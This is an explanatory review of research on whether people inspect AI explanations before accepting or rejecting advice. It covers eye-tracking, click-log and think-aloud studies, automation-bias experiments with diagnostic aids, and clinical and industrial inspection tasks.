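# Do people read AI explanations before they accept or reject the advice? Evidence from eye tracking, clicks and think-aloud studies

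## What it means to inspect an AI rationale, and how inspection is recorded

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where doctors looked during a hospital simulation. An intensive care doctor treats a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and chooses a dose of intravenous fluid for the next hour. A screen near the bed then shows the dose an AI system recommends, with four explanations: a description in words of how much better that dose is than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the patient's short-term risk of death, a ranked list of the five pieces of patient data that counted most, and the three past cases that most influenced the system's training. The doctor then confirms the original prescription or changes it.

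An AI rationale is any reason that an AI system shows with its output. The overseer is the person who can accept, change or reject that output, in this case the doctor. Designers often present explanations as the way an overseer catches the system's errors, and legal duties of human oversight rely on a similar expectation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes the intuition that someone who sees a faulty explanation will scrutinise the recommendation more carefully and be less likely to follow it. Explanations can only work this way if people read them and use what they read.

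### Kinds of rationale

Feature-based rationales highlight or rank the inputs that weighed most in the output, such as words in a text, areas of a scan or the patient data on the doctor's screen. Example-based rationales point to earlier cases. A written justification gives the reason in words, sometimes very few. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift-planning tool, tried out on hospital staff, in which a typical justification was "reduction of overstaffing". Chatbots attach citations and links, which point to where the reader might find a reason. Language models can also display a reasoning trace, the text they produce on the way to an answer, in full or as a summary. Software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for a user, may present a plan of the steps ahead and wait for approval.

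These forms take very different amounts of work to inspect. A ranked bar chart takes less looking than a paragraph, as Nagendran and colleagues point out about their four explanations, and a reasoning trace can run to many pages.

Rationales also differ in faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what actually produced the output. The shift-planning tool uses rules to add up penalties for bad staffing levels and breaches of the scheduling regulations. Its explanation names the penalty that the proposed change reduces most, so the stated reason is a real part of the calculation. Other systems don't guarantee this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention cases in which the recommendation is correct and the explanation wrong, or the reverse. An overseer who carefully reads a wrong explanation may reject good advice because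 of it.

### Five stages, each of which can fail

Inspection has five stages: opening the rationale, looking at it, reading it, checking it against the evidence, and acting on the result. People can stop at any stage.

When the interface puts the rationale behind a button, tab or link, a person must first open it, and many people never do. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026) cites survey figures from 45 markets in which only 4% of respondents always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines. When the rationale is on the screen from the start, as it was for the doctor, the person first has to look at it.

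People can look at text without taking it in. Their eyes can move along a line while their mind is elsewhere, and Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cite an estimate that this happens during 20 to 40% of reading time. People also skim on purpose. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read the explanations in detail, although the experimenters had assumed they would judge whether an explanation seemed reasonable or showed a bias.

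Checking means going outside the rationale, to the patient's chart, the source document or the shift plan. One participant in a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), described it this way: "I considered whether the AI's decision was based off the evidence". This stage usually takes the most effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the time and effort of finding out whether the AI is right against the ease of going along with it. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, some people will do that instead and others will accept the advice unchecked.

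The nurse-scheduling study shows how people can look at advice more while checking it less. Rollwagen and colleagues fitted 16 hospital staff with eye-tracking glasses and had them accept or decline six suggested shift changes with explanations and six without. With explanations on the screen, the median share of viewing time on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the shift plan itself, where a planner could see whether a change made sense, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Acceptance hardly changed, at 4.50 out of six against 4.44. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to verify by eye. That may be so, but extra text in one region lowers the shares for the others, and the absolute viewing times did not reliably change. The number of accepted changes also doesn't show whether people accepted the right ones.

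A doctor may spot a flaw in the explanation and still follow the AI's advice, out of doubt or haste. A doctor may also reject a recommended dose without reading the explanation, because the dose looks absurd. A good decision is therefore weak evidence of a good inspection, which is the main reason to record the inspection process.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

To judge the outcome of each decision, we need to know whether the advice was right and whether the overseer accepted it. The percentages in the table are shares of all trials and come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. The figures for accepted advice were calculated by subtraction.

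| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (54.2%) | Underreliance (20.8%) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (15.3%) | Appropriate rejection (9.7%) |

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes this definition but calls the goal elusive. When there are many possible answers, rejecting wrong advice is not enough for a good outcome, since a doctor can reject one dangerous dose and then choose another.

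The rows measure different things, and the bottom row is essential for judging oversight. Participants in this experiment rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected about 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart only a little. With one of the experiment's interfaces, participants accepted 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another. Because the AI was usually right, the more accepting group made more appropriate decisions overall, roughly 67% against 62%, even though it caught fewer of the AI's errors.

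Agreement is also ambiguous because a doctor who prescribes the recommended dose might have chosen it without the advice. Raees and Papangelis warn that such overlap can be mistaken for reliance, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments in their review had people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. Research teams still score the results differently, so overreliance rates from two experiments may not measure the same thing. For example, a person might start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it. The traditional scoring counts this as overreliance, while a newer scheme excludes the case because the advice changed nothing.

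### How far advice moves a decision

With a first and a final answer in hand, researchers can measure influence. For yes-or-no questions and other choices they often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's. For numbers such as doses there is a finer measure, usually under the name "weight of advice":

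influence of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the doctor first prescribes 200 millilitres an hour, the AI recommends 400, and the doctor settles on 250. The doctor moved 50 of a possible 200, so the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor kept the original dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the recommendation in full.

Yaniv (2004) used this measure in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, where students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another student's estimate, and could then revise their own. The mean weight in the first experiment was 0.27, below the 0.5 that equal weighting would give. Yaniv wrote the formula with absolute values, which works when the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, as it did in over 95% of his cases. Outside that range, the absolute values hide the direction of the move. A doctor who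 cuts the dose from 200 to 150 after the AI recommends 400 would also score 0.25. The signed version above gives −0.25, and an overshoot to 450 gives 1.25. Both versions are unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. If the AI recommends 210 and the doctor goes from 200 to 220, the score is 2 even though the change in dose is trivial.

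A person can also end near the advice without being swayed much by it, a point that *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes about predictions from a statistical model. Suppose the AI says 400 and two doctors both end at 392. The doctor who started at 200 moved 96% of the way to the advice and scores 0.96, while the one who started at 390 moved only 20% of the way and scores 0.2.

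Different behavior can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.25 could come from a group in which everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from one in which a quarter of the people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled over 100,000 observations from 49 experiments and found that people often choose between their own answer and the adviser's instead of blending them. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, but in some experiments rejecting the advice outright was more common. The difference matters for oversight because a person who fully adopts one recommendation in four also adopts any error in it in full.

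None of these scores shows that anybody inspected a reason. Yaniv's students received only numbers, with no justification, yet in his third experiment they gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it. They were judging the advice partly by what they already knew. An overseer's low score on bad advice may also come from prior knowledge.

### Ways of recording inspection

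Process tracing means recording how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. Its methods differ in which of the five stages they can capture.

Eye tracking records where people look. A camera follows the pupils, and software identifies fixations, brief pauses of the eye on one spot, which in reading typically last about 200 to 250 milliseconds according to *Feedback beyond accuracy*. Researchers mark regions on the display, such as the recommendation, each explanation and the patient chart, then count the fixations in each or add up their durations to get a dwell time. To infer thought from gaze, they rely on the "eye-mind assumption" that gaze is tightly linked to the focus of attention, which several studies listed in *From eye movements to scanpath networks* have challenged. Even where the link holds, longer gaze is not always better. Cho and Lim showed 23 students simulated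 chatbot answers with the sources laid out in four ways. Small source labels at the ends of sentences drew about half the dwell time of a separate panel or a row of cards, yet more students named them the best design than any other. Students probably looked at the panel for longer because they had to work out which source belonged to which claim. A clear rationale may need only a short glance, especially from someone who knows the subject. Dwell time also depends on how researchers mark the regions. When Cho and Lim widened the borders around the small labels, dwell time on them grew because the borders took in the neighbouring text.

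Gaze switches are better evidence that someone checked the explanation. Researchers count how often the eyes move from one marked region to another. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, a study of pilots, calls this the transition count for a pair of regions. A doctor who looks back and forth between an explanation and the patient's chart is plausibly comparing them. But a doctor who is confused can make the same eye movements, and one who remembers the chart can compare the two without looking back at it.

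Click logs record when someone opens a rationale, and they are easy to collect at scale, including in ordinary work. They don't show whether someone read text that was visible without a click. Cho and Lim note that people can notice, read or compare a source without clicking on it. A click also establishes only that the text appeared, since someone may open a panel out of habit and close it again.

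Response times are most useful for showing that someone did not read an explanation. The eye makes at most about ten fixations in two seconds, so a person who approves a page of reasoning in that time has not read it. Long times are much harder to interpret, since they can reflect careful reading, confusion, an interruption, daydreaming or a decision to work the problem out alone. In the meta-analysis by Mézière and colleagues, neither total reading time nor average fixation length reliably separated attentive reading from mind wandering, although only three datasets reported total time for whole passages or sentences. Readers did skip more words and make fewer fixations on each word when their minds wandered, but detecting this requires an eye tracker and word-by-word analysis.

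Hidden test items check whether a person has read the rationale. The experimenter plants something in it that only a reader would respond to, such as an instruction to choose a certain answer or a statement that contradicts the evidence. A response is good evidence that the person read the passage. A missing response is ambiguous, because the person may have read the planted sentence but thought it was a glitch or not compared it with anything. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* leaves open the question of how to test people's understanding without prompting them to read more closely. Someone who discovers one planted error will presumably read the next rationale with more suspicion than they would at work.

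Think-aloud is the only one of these methods that gives direct access to checking and to the reasons for acting. Participants say what they are thinking while they do the task, so a researcher can hear a doctor remark that an explanation ignores the patient's kidney function and then hear what the doctor concludes from that. Nagendran and colleagues' main objections are that speaking can change how people approach the task, adds mental load, and produces talk that researchers must interpret instead of numbers. Interpretation was difficult in the nurse-scheduling study, where four researchers independently sorted interview passages into themes. Their agreement fell short of the threshold they had set, even after they revised the categories, so they settled the scheme in a joint session. Participants in that study also talked while the glasses recorded their gaze, so some of the time they spent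 looking at the shift plan may have been time spent explaining it aloud.

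## Earlier experiments with automated aids: skipping the check, and looking without noticing

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were recording whether operators checked automated diagnoses well before language models could explain them. Some of the most detailed records come from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported two experiments in which a conventional diagnostic aid worked correctly for a while and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The aid never gave a reason, so the results concern the last two stages of inspection, checking and acting, and can't show whether people read explanations.

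### The space-capsule task

Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, the aid displayed a diagnosis, and the participant had to send a repair order for the right fault. After a wrong order, the alarm stayed on and the participant had to control the system by hand until the real fault was repaired. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

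Participants could check a diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values. Each item stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the click log recorded which items each person had opened.

For every fault, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults took two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest took two readings plus two interventions in the system, because the readings alone could not separate two possible faults. The checking score was the share of these steps that a participant completed between the alarm and the first repair order:

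checking score = necessary steps completed / necessary steps for that fault

Someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 0.75, and opening other readings did not raise the score. The researchers also kept a looser score that counted every reading that could have been useful.

These participants knew how to check the aid's diagnoses because they were engineering students who had spent a session of more than four hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before acting on it.

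### Skipping the check

The group's first experiment with this method had 24 participants. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of them followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without checking it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to do this.

The share was far higher in a similar experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). After eleven correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 74% of the 23 participants followed it. About four in five of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed. Over the first nine faults, these participants had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the few who later caught the error.

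This experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail in training makes people more careful. For half the participants, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The others only heard that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of those who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. But experiencing missed alarms did not make people check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and about equal shares of both groups followed the wrong diagnosis.

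Experiencing a wrong diagnosis did make students check diagnoses more carefully. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment with 88 students. This is evidently the second experiment in the 2012 paper, since the design and every count match. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it. In the longer sessions, students with the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings for correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. After the early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped sharply and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking.

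Participants also checked less thoroughly when the check was harder. In the first of the two experiments in the 2012 paper, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when checking a fault required two readings, but 91.1% when it also required interventions. The drop was largest among people whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. Most of them still opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions, which took more work. Several later experiments deliberately vary how much effort it takes to check an AI's answer.

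### Looking without noticing

That experiment had 56 participants: 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 participants followed it. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people working without the aid got it right. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 sent the wrong repair order even though they had opened every reading they needed, including the ones that contradicted the diagnosis.

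| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, check incomplete | Of these, check complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, the checking score did not reliably separate the people who caught the error from those who missed it, but the time they spent on each reading did. Those who caught it slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. On earlier faults, where the aid was right, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading.

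The 11 people might have seen the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway, or they might never have taken it in. To find out, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked which readings the participant had opened and what they showed. Five people had followed the wrong diagnosis after a complete check, and four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fifth person remembered all the contradictory evidence but could give no clear reason for his decision. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, four failed the same memory test.

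Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and liken it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The memory evidence is weak because it rests on four people, who were questioned after the decision. Someone who had just accepted the diagnosis may have remembered the flow as normal because that fitted the diagnosis, while people who rejected it had a good reason to remember the odd reading. The steady pace in the first experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on memory, although it can't show what any one person was thinking.

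A person can open and look at every necessary reading without comparing it with the diagnosis, which limits what any record of gaze or clicks can show. Manzey and colleagues point to an earlier flight-simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight system's mode and still got the mode wrong. Timing helps only partly, because we would also expect an attentive person to keep a steady pace when the aid is right. A steady pace is therefore a warning sign only to an experimenter who already knows that the aid is wrong. Logs from ordinary work can show that someone skipped a check, but not how well they did the checks they completed.

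A person might likewise open the source cited in an AI rationale and miss that it contradicts the stated reason. These experiments make that plausible but did not test it. Their participants had long training and compared a few readings with a short diagnosis that the readings unequivocally contradicted. Source documents are longer, and contradictions in them are often less clear. A stated reason might also draw attention to the abnormal reading or away from it, and experiments with an aid that gives no reasons cannot show which.

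### Complacency and automation bias as problems of attention

Researchers use two overlapping terms, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means using the system's output instead of properly examining the available information. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because no alarm sounded, and to commission errors, this field's name for overreliance.

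Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the two literatures together and traced both problems largely to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Manzey and colleagues add a feedback loop in which each correct diagnosis raises trust, and higher trust leads people to put less effort into checking. The reduced effort has no bad consequences as long as the aid is right, so it becomes a habit. A failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

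Most of the Berlin errors fit this account. People who skipped readings had stopped gathering some of the evidence, and people who looked without noticing had apparently stopped processing it. Only one of the 11 people who erred in the 88-person experiment clearly knew of the contradictory evidence and discounted it, which is another common account of automation bias.

These experiments give less support to other parts of the account. Everyone had the same number of competing tasks, so the experiments cannot show that workload caused the errors. The feedback loop predicts more errors after a longer run of good advice, but six of 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after twenty. However, the longest sessions lasted about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues note that such habits develop over months and years at work.

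Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the point about instructions, since errors occurred even though every participant had been warned to check. The results for training are more encouraging, because a single wrong diagnosis early in the session was associated with a fall in errors from nine in 44 to two in 44. The reduction was large but didn't eliminate the errors, and nobody tested whether it lasted beyond the session.

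### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Calling operators complacent means saying they checked less than they should have, which makes no sense until someone has worked out how much checking would be optimal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in accident investigations, quotes their complaint that the label blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

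The Berlin group met part of this objection by listing the readings that each diagnosis required. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, participants opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not required, while still opening about 93.5% of the required ones. A simple count of clicks would have made them look increasingly careless, when they had mostly learned which readings mattered. But the list only defines a complete check and doesn't settle whether making one every time is worthwhile.

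Suppose that a check takes 30 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 100 cases. Thirty seconds is realistic for this task, since participants with the two less automated versions of the aid took about 28 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order. If a check always exposes a wrong diagnosis, checking 100 cases takes 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, and catches one error on average. Checking pays only if catching that error is worth more than 50 minutes of the operator's time:

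break-even value = time per check / (error rate × share of errors a check catches) = 30 seconds / (0.01 × 1) = 50 minutes

If a wrong repair order causes ten minutes of extra work, an operator who checks every case spends 50 minutes on checks to save ten. Skipping the check is the better policy, even though an operator who skips it will follow every wrong diagnosis. If a wrong order causes damage that takes 100 hours to repair, checking every case is clearly worthwhile. Checking breaks even when a wrong order causes 50 minutes of extra work. That threshold would be five minutes if the aid were wrong in one case out of ten, and 100 minutes if the operator looked without noticing half the time, because each check would catch only half as many errors.

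By this standard, it is hard to say whether the Berlin participants checked too little. They did not know the aid's error rate, and they received €70 for completing the study. They were told to check every diagnosis, however, and fell short of that. In real work, the person who spends the 30 seconds checking is often not the one harmed by a missed error, so a shortcut that makes sense for the operator may be bad for the patient or passenger.

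*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the idea of optimal checking to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently overall but became more efficient over time. The lower efficiency could suggest complacency, but the article concludes that the improvement does not fit that explanation. In this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the example above a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Whether an operator is judged complacent therefore depends partly on how the researcher models the costs.

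Moray and Inagaki's objection can excuse an operator who skips a check, but it hardly excuses one who looks without noticing, because that operator spends the 30 seconds and still misses the error. It would have been better to skip the check and use the time for something else.

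## Eye-tracking experiments: where people look when the advice is wrong

In the Berlin experiments, people checked an aid that gave no reasons. Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors reasons on the screen and recorded whether they looked at them when the advice was dangerous.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated hospital

Nineteen doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses each saw six simulated patients. Before the advice appeared, they examined a mannequin, a paper chart and a monitor of vital signs, then prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A 60-inch screen then showed the AI's doses, with one of four explanations in each corner. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system, making four safe and two extreme over- or underdoses.

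Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times per patient when the recommended doses were unsafe, compared with 704 times when they were safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but this difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors from bad advice.

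The doctors did look at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues calculated how much gaze each region would get by chance, given its share of the doctor's view. The four explanations each got between 3.3 and 6.1 times that amount, compared with 1.6 times for the paper chart and 12.5 times for the vital signs monitor. On average, the explanations together received roughly 40% of all fixations on the AI screen, whether the advice was safe or not.

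The experiment was also too small to show that unsafe advice makes no difference to how much people look at explanations. The researchers calculated afterwards that 19 doctors were too few to detect such a difference. When the advice was unsafe, the average number of fixations per explanation rose by 25%, and the four explanations together accounted for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations on the screen. A larger experiment might find that unsafe advice makes doctors look more at the explanations, though with a weaker effect than on how much they look at the recommended dose.

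It is less clear how much looking longer would have helped the doctors, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The ranked list of patient data, for example, stayed the same when the dose changed. At best, a doctor could have noticed that the explanation did not fit the dose. Nagendran and colleagues chose this design because varying the quality of the explanations would have required many more groups, and they list it as a limitation. The experiment therefore measured how much doctors looked at the explanations, but not whether better ones would have helped them.

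The doctors gave the explanations an overall rating of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four kinds were unrelated to how often they had looked at each. The past cases that had influenced the system's training got the lowest rating, 1.4, yet the doctors looked at them most for their size, possibly because this was one of the wordier explanations.

### How often the doctors stopped the unsafe dose

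*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers the same experiment and reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. The 19 doctors in the eye-tracking paper are evidently the half whose glasses gave usable data, since the set-up and the counts match. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence.

After choosing a final dose, each doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to deliver the AI's dose. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for senior help, while the 29% for safe advice does not. Counting those requests as detecting unsafe advice is generous, because doctors had already asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice.

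The doctors seem to have caught most of the unsafe doses without going back to the patient data, since their fixations on the chart, the monitor and the mannequin did not reliably increase after unsafe advice. They probably had little need to look again, because each had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme. One was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Remembering their own dose would have been enough to see the problem. Subtler errors would be harder to catch, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of doses may have inflated the stopping rate.

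The researchers found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice on the influence score described earlier. A doctor might stop the AI from giving a dose that is far too high, yet still prescribe somewhat more than they had planned to before seeing the advice.

Senior doctors made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with usable gaze recordings. The gaze results therefore mostly describe junior doctors, who asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

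### A card that points back to the image

An explanation can also show people where to check the advice. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested this kind of explanation on 56 people with clinical training, nearly half of them medical students. Participants judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each image came with a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, that was right for 18 images and wrong for six.

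Half the participants also had a button labelled "View evidence". Clicking it opened a card that named a region of the X-ray to check and described the signs of fluid there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card did not give a diagnosis or a confidence score, and it did not highlight anything on the image.

When the advice was wrong, participants with the card switched their gaze between the recommendation and the image an average of 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 for those without it. They also looked at the image for longer (5.12 seconds compared with 4.26). In the researchers' statistical model, the card was associated with about 36% more switching when the advice was wrong and 17% more when it was right. The extra checking was therefore greatest where people needed it most, but this may be because the card's hints better suited the six images that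 were shown with wrong advice to every participant. The comparison between the two groups on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because both groups saw the same images with the same recommendations.

The share of time people spent on the image did not change, so the card group took longer over the whole decision. They might have been checking more thoroughly, or the extra panel might have slowed them down. The switching rate gives some support to the first explanation. When the advice was wrong, participants with the card switched 1.09 times per second, compared with 0.91 for the others, so longer decisions alone don't explain the extra switches. But the increase in rate was only just statistically significant.

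The extra looking made little difference to the decisions. Participants with the card rejected the wrong recommendation in 95 of 168 decisions (56.5%), compared with 86 of 168 (51.2%) for participants without it. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as a gain in performance. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since nobody judged the images without AI, we can't tell whether the wrong advice misled people or the six images were hard.

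Han and colleagues also recorded whether participants took a visible step to check the advice, such as zooming in on the image or opening the card. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

| Response to wrong advice | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no recorded check | 63 | 52 |
| Accepted after a recorded check | 19 | 21 |
| Rejected after a recorded check | 29 | 42 |
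| Rejected, no recorded check | 57 | 53 |

People accepted the advice without a recorded check in 63 decisions without the card and 52 with it, but this comparison favours the card because opening it counted as a check and only one group could open it. The bottom row matters more for oversight, because it shows that without the card, about two-thirds of the correct rejections came from people for whom the software recorded no check. They had presumably just looked at the X-ray. An employer who relied on such a log would have called them careless even though their decisions were correct.

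### Why the two experiments might differ

Doctors did not clearly look more at the explanations or the patient data when the advice was unsafe, whereas the X-ray card was associated with more looking at the evidence when the advice was wrong. One plausible reason is the content of the explanations. Those shown to the doctors mostly supported the recommended dose by describing how much better it was than the alternatives and what had led to it. A doctor who doubted the dose would have found little there to test that doubt. The X-ray card showed people where they could check the AI's answer, without arguing for it.

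However, the experiments made different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared people who had the card with people who did not. Nagendran and colleagues gave explanations to every doctor and compared safe advice with unsafe advice, so their experiment can't show whether the doctors would have gone back to the chart more or less often without explanations.

Looking at the evidence was also more useful in the X-ray task. The X-ray stayed on the screen next to the recommendation and could show whether there was fluid around the lungs, whereas in the dosing task the doctors had already read the patient's chart, which doesn't contain the right dose. Han and colleagues also designed their wrong recommendations to be plausible enough to need checking, while the unsafe doses were extreme. Finally, the X-ray experiment had 336 wrong recommendations before exclusions, compared with 38 unsafe ones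 in the doctors' gaze recordings. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers would need to compare both kinds of explanation on the same cases.

A fact-checking experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that an interface can draw people to the evidence. In *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), 40 people judged claims about COVID-19 using a mock AI system. For each claim, the system listed five news articles, rated each source's reputation and how far the article supported the claim, and combined the ratings into a verdict. In one version, participants could change the ratings with sliders and watch the verdict update.

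Participants spent more time reading the original articles when they had the sliders, and they did not report a higher mental workload. In both versions, they looked at the verdict less than at the headlines and ratings. The sliders may have encouraged people to question the AI's inputs by going to the sources. But participants had no time limit, and the paper doesn't report whether the sliders made their judgements more accurate.

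### Highlights in the wrong place

An explanation that points people to evidence can backfire if it points to the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) showed this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, using a simulated inspection job in a chocolate factory. In each of two experiments, 30 people looked at photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had up to five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty.

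Before each photograph, participants saw a verdict from a simulated AI system. In one part of the experiment they saw only the verdict, and in the other a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the system reported one. The system got 70% of the moulds right. For another 10%, its verdict was right but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the real fault. The remaining 20% were false alarms and missed faults. The second experiment used only the type of fault that was hardest to spot.

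| What the system did | Errors in experiment 1, without box → with box | Errors in experiment 2, without box → with box |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault, box in the right place | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Reported a fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Reported a fault that did not exist | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| Missed a fault, so showed no box | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |

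Only the changes in the first two rows were statistically reliable. The second row is a clear case of underreliance caused by a bad explanation. The AI had correctly reported a fault, but many participants saw an intact bar in the box and decided the mould was fine.

Eye tracking showed that when the box was in the wrong place, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould than they did without a box (0.7 seconds compared with 1.2 in the first experiment, and 1.6 compared with 2.6 in the second). They also looked at the real fault less often. In the second experiment, they looked at it in 53.6% of these trials, compared with 74.9% without a box. Unlike the people in Berlin who looked without noticing, most of these participants probably went wrong because they never looked at the fault. They did not look at it in 46.4% of these trials, which is close to the error rate of 54.1%.

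The same shortcut worked well for false alarms. Participants checked the box, saw an intact bar and rejected the verdict after searching the rest of the mould for about half as long as they did without a box. They made no more errors than without one, because there was no fault to find. But a false alarm and a misplaced box look the same at first, because in both cases the system reports a fault and marks an intact bar. Participants could tell them apart only by searching the other 80 bars, and the box discouraged them from doing so.

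On balance, the boxes still helped. In the second experiment's 150 trials, they prevented about 22 errors per person when they were in the right place and caused about four when they were in the wrong place. A chocolate factory would probably accept that trade-off, but an overseer who has to catch rare but serious faults might not, because the average hides the cases in which the explanation made people perform worse.

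Müller and colleagues found that search times differed widely between participants but varied gradually, and only a few people barely searched at all. The reduced search was therefore not due only to a few careless people.

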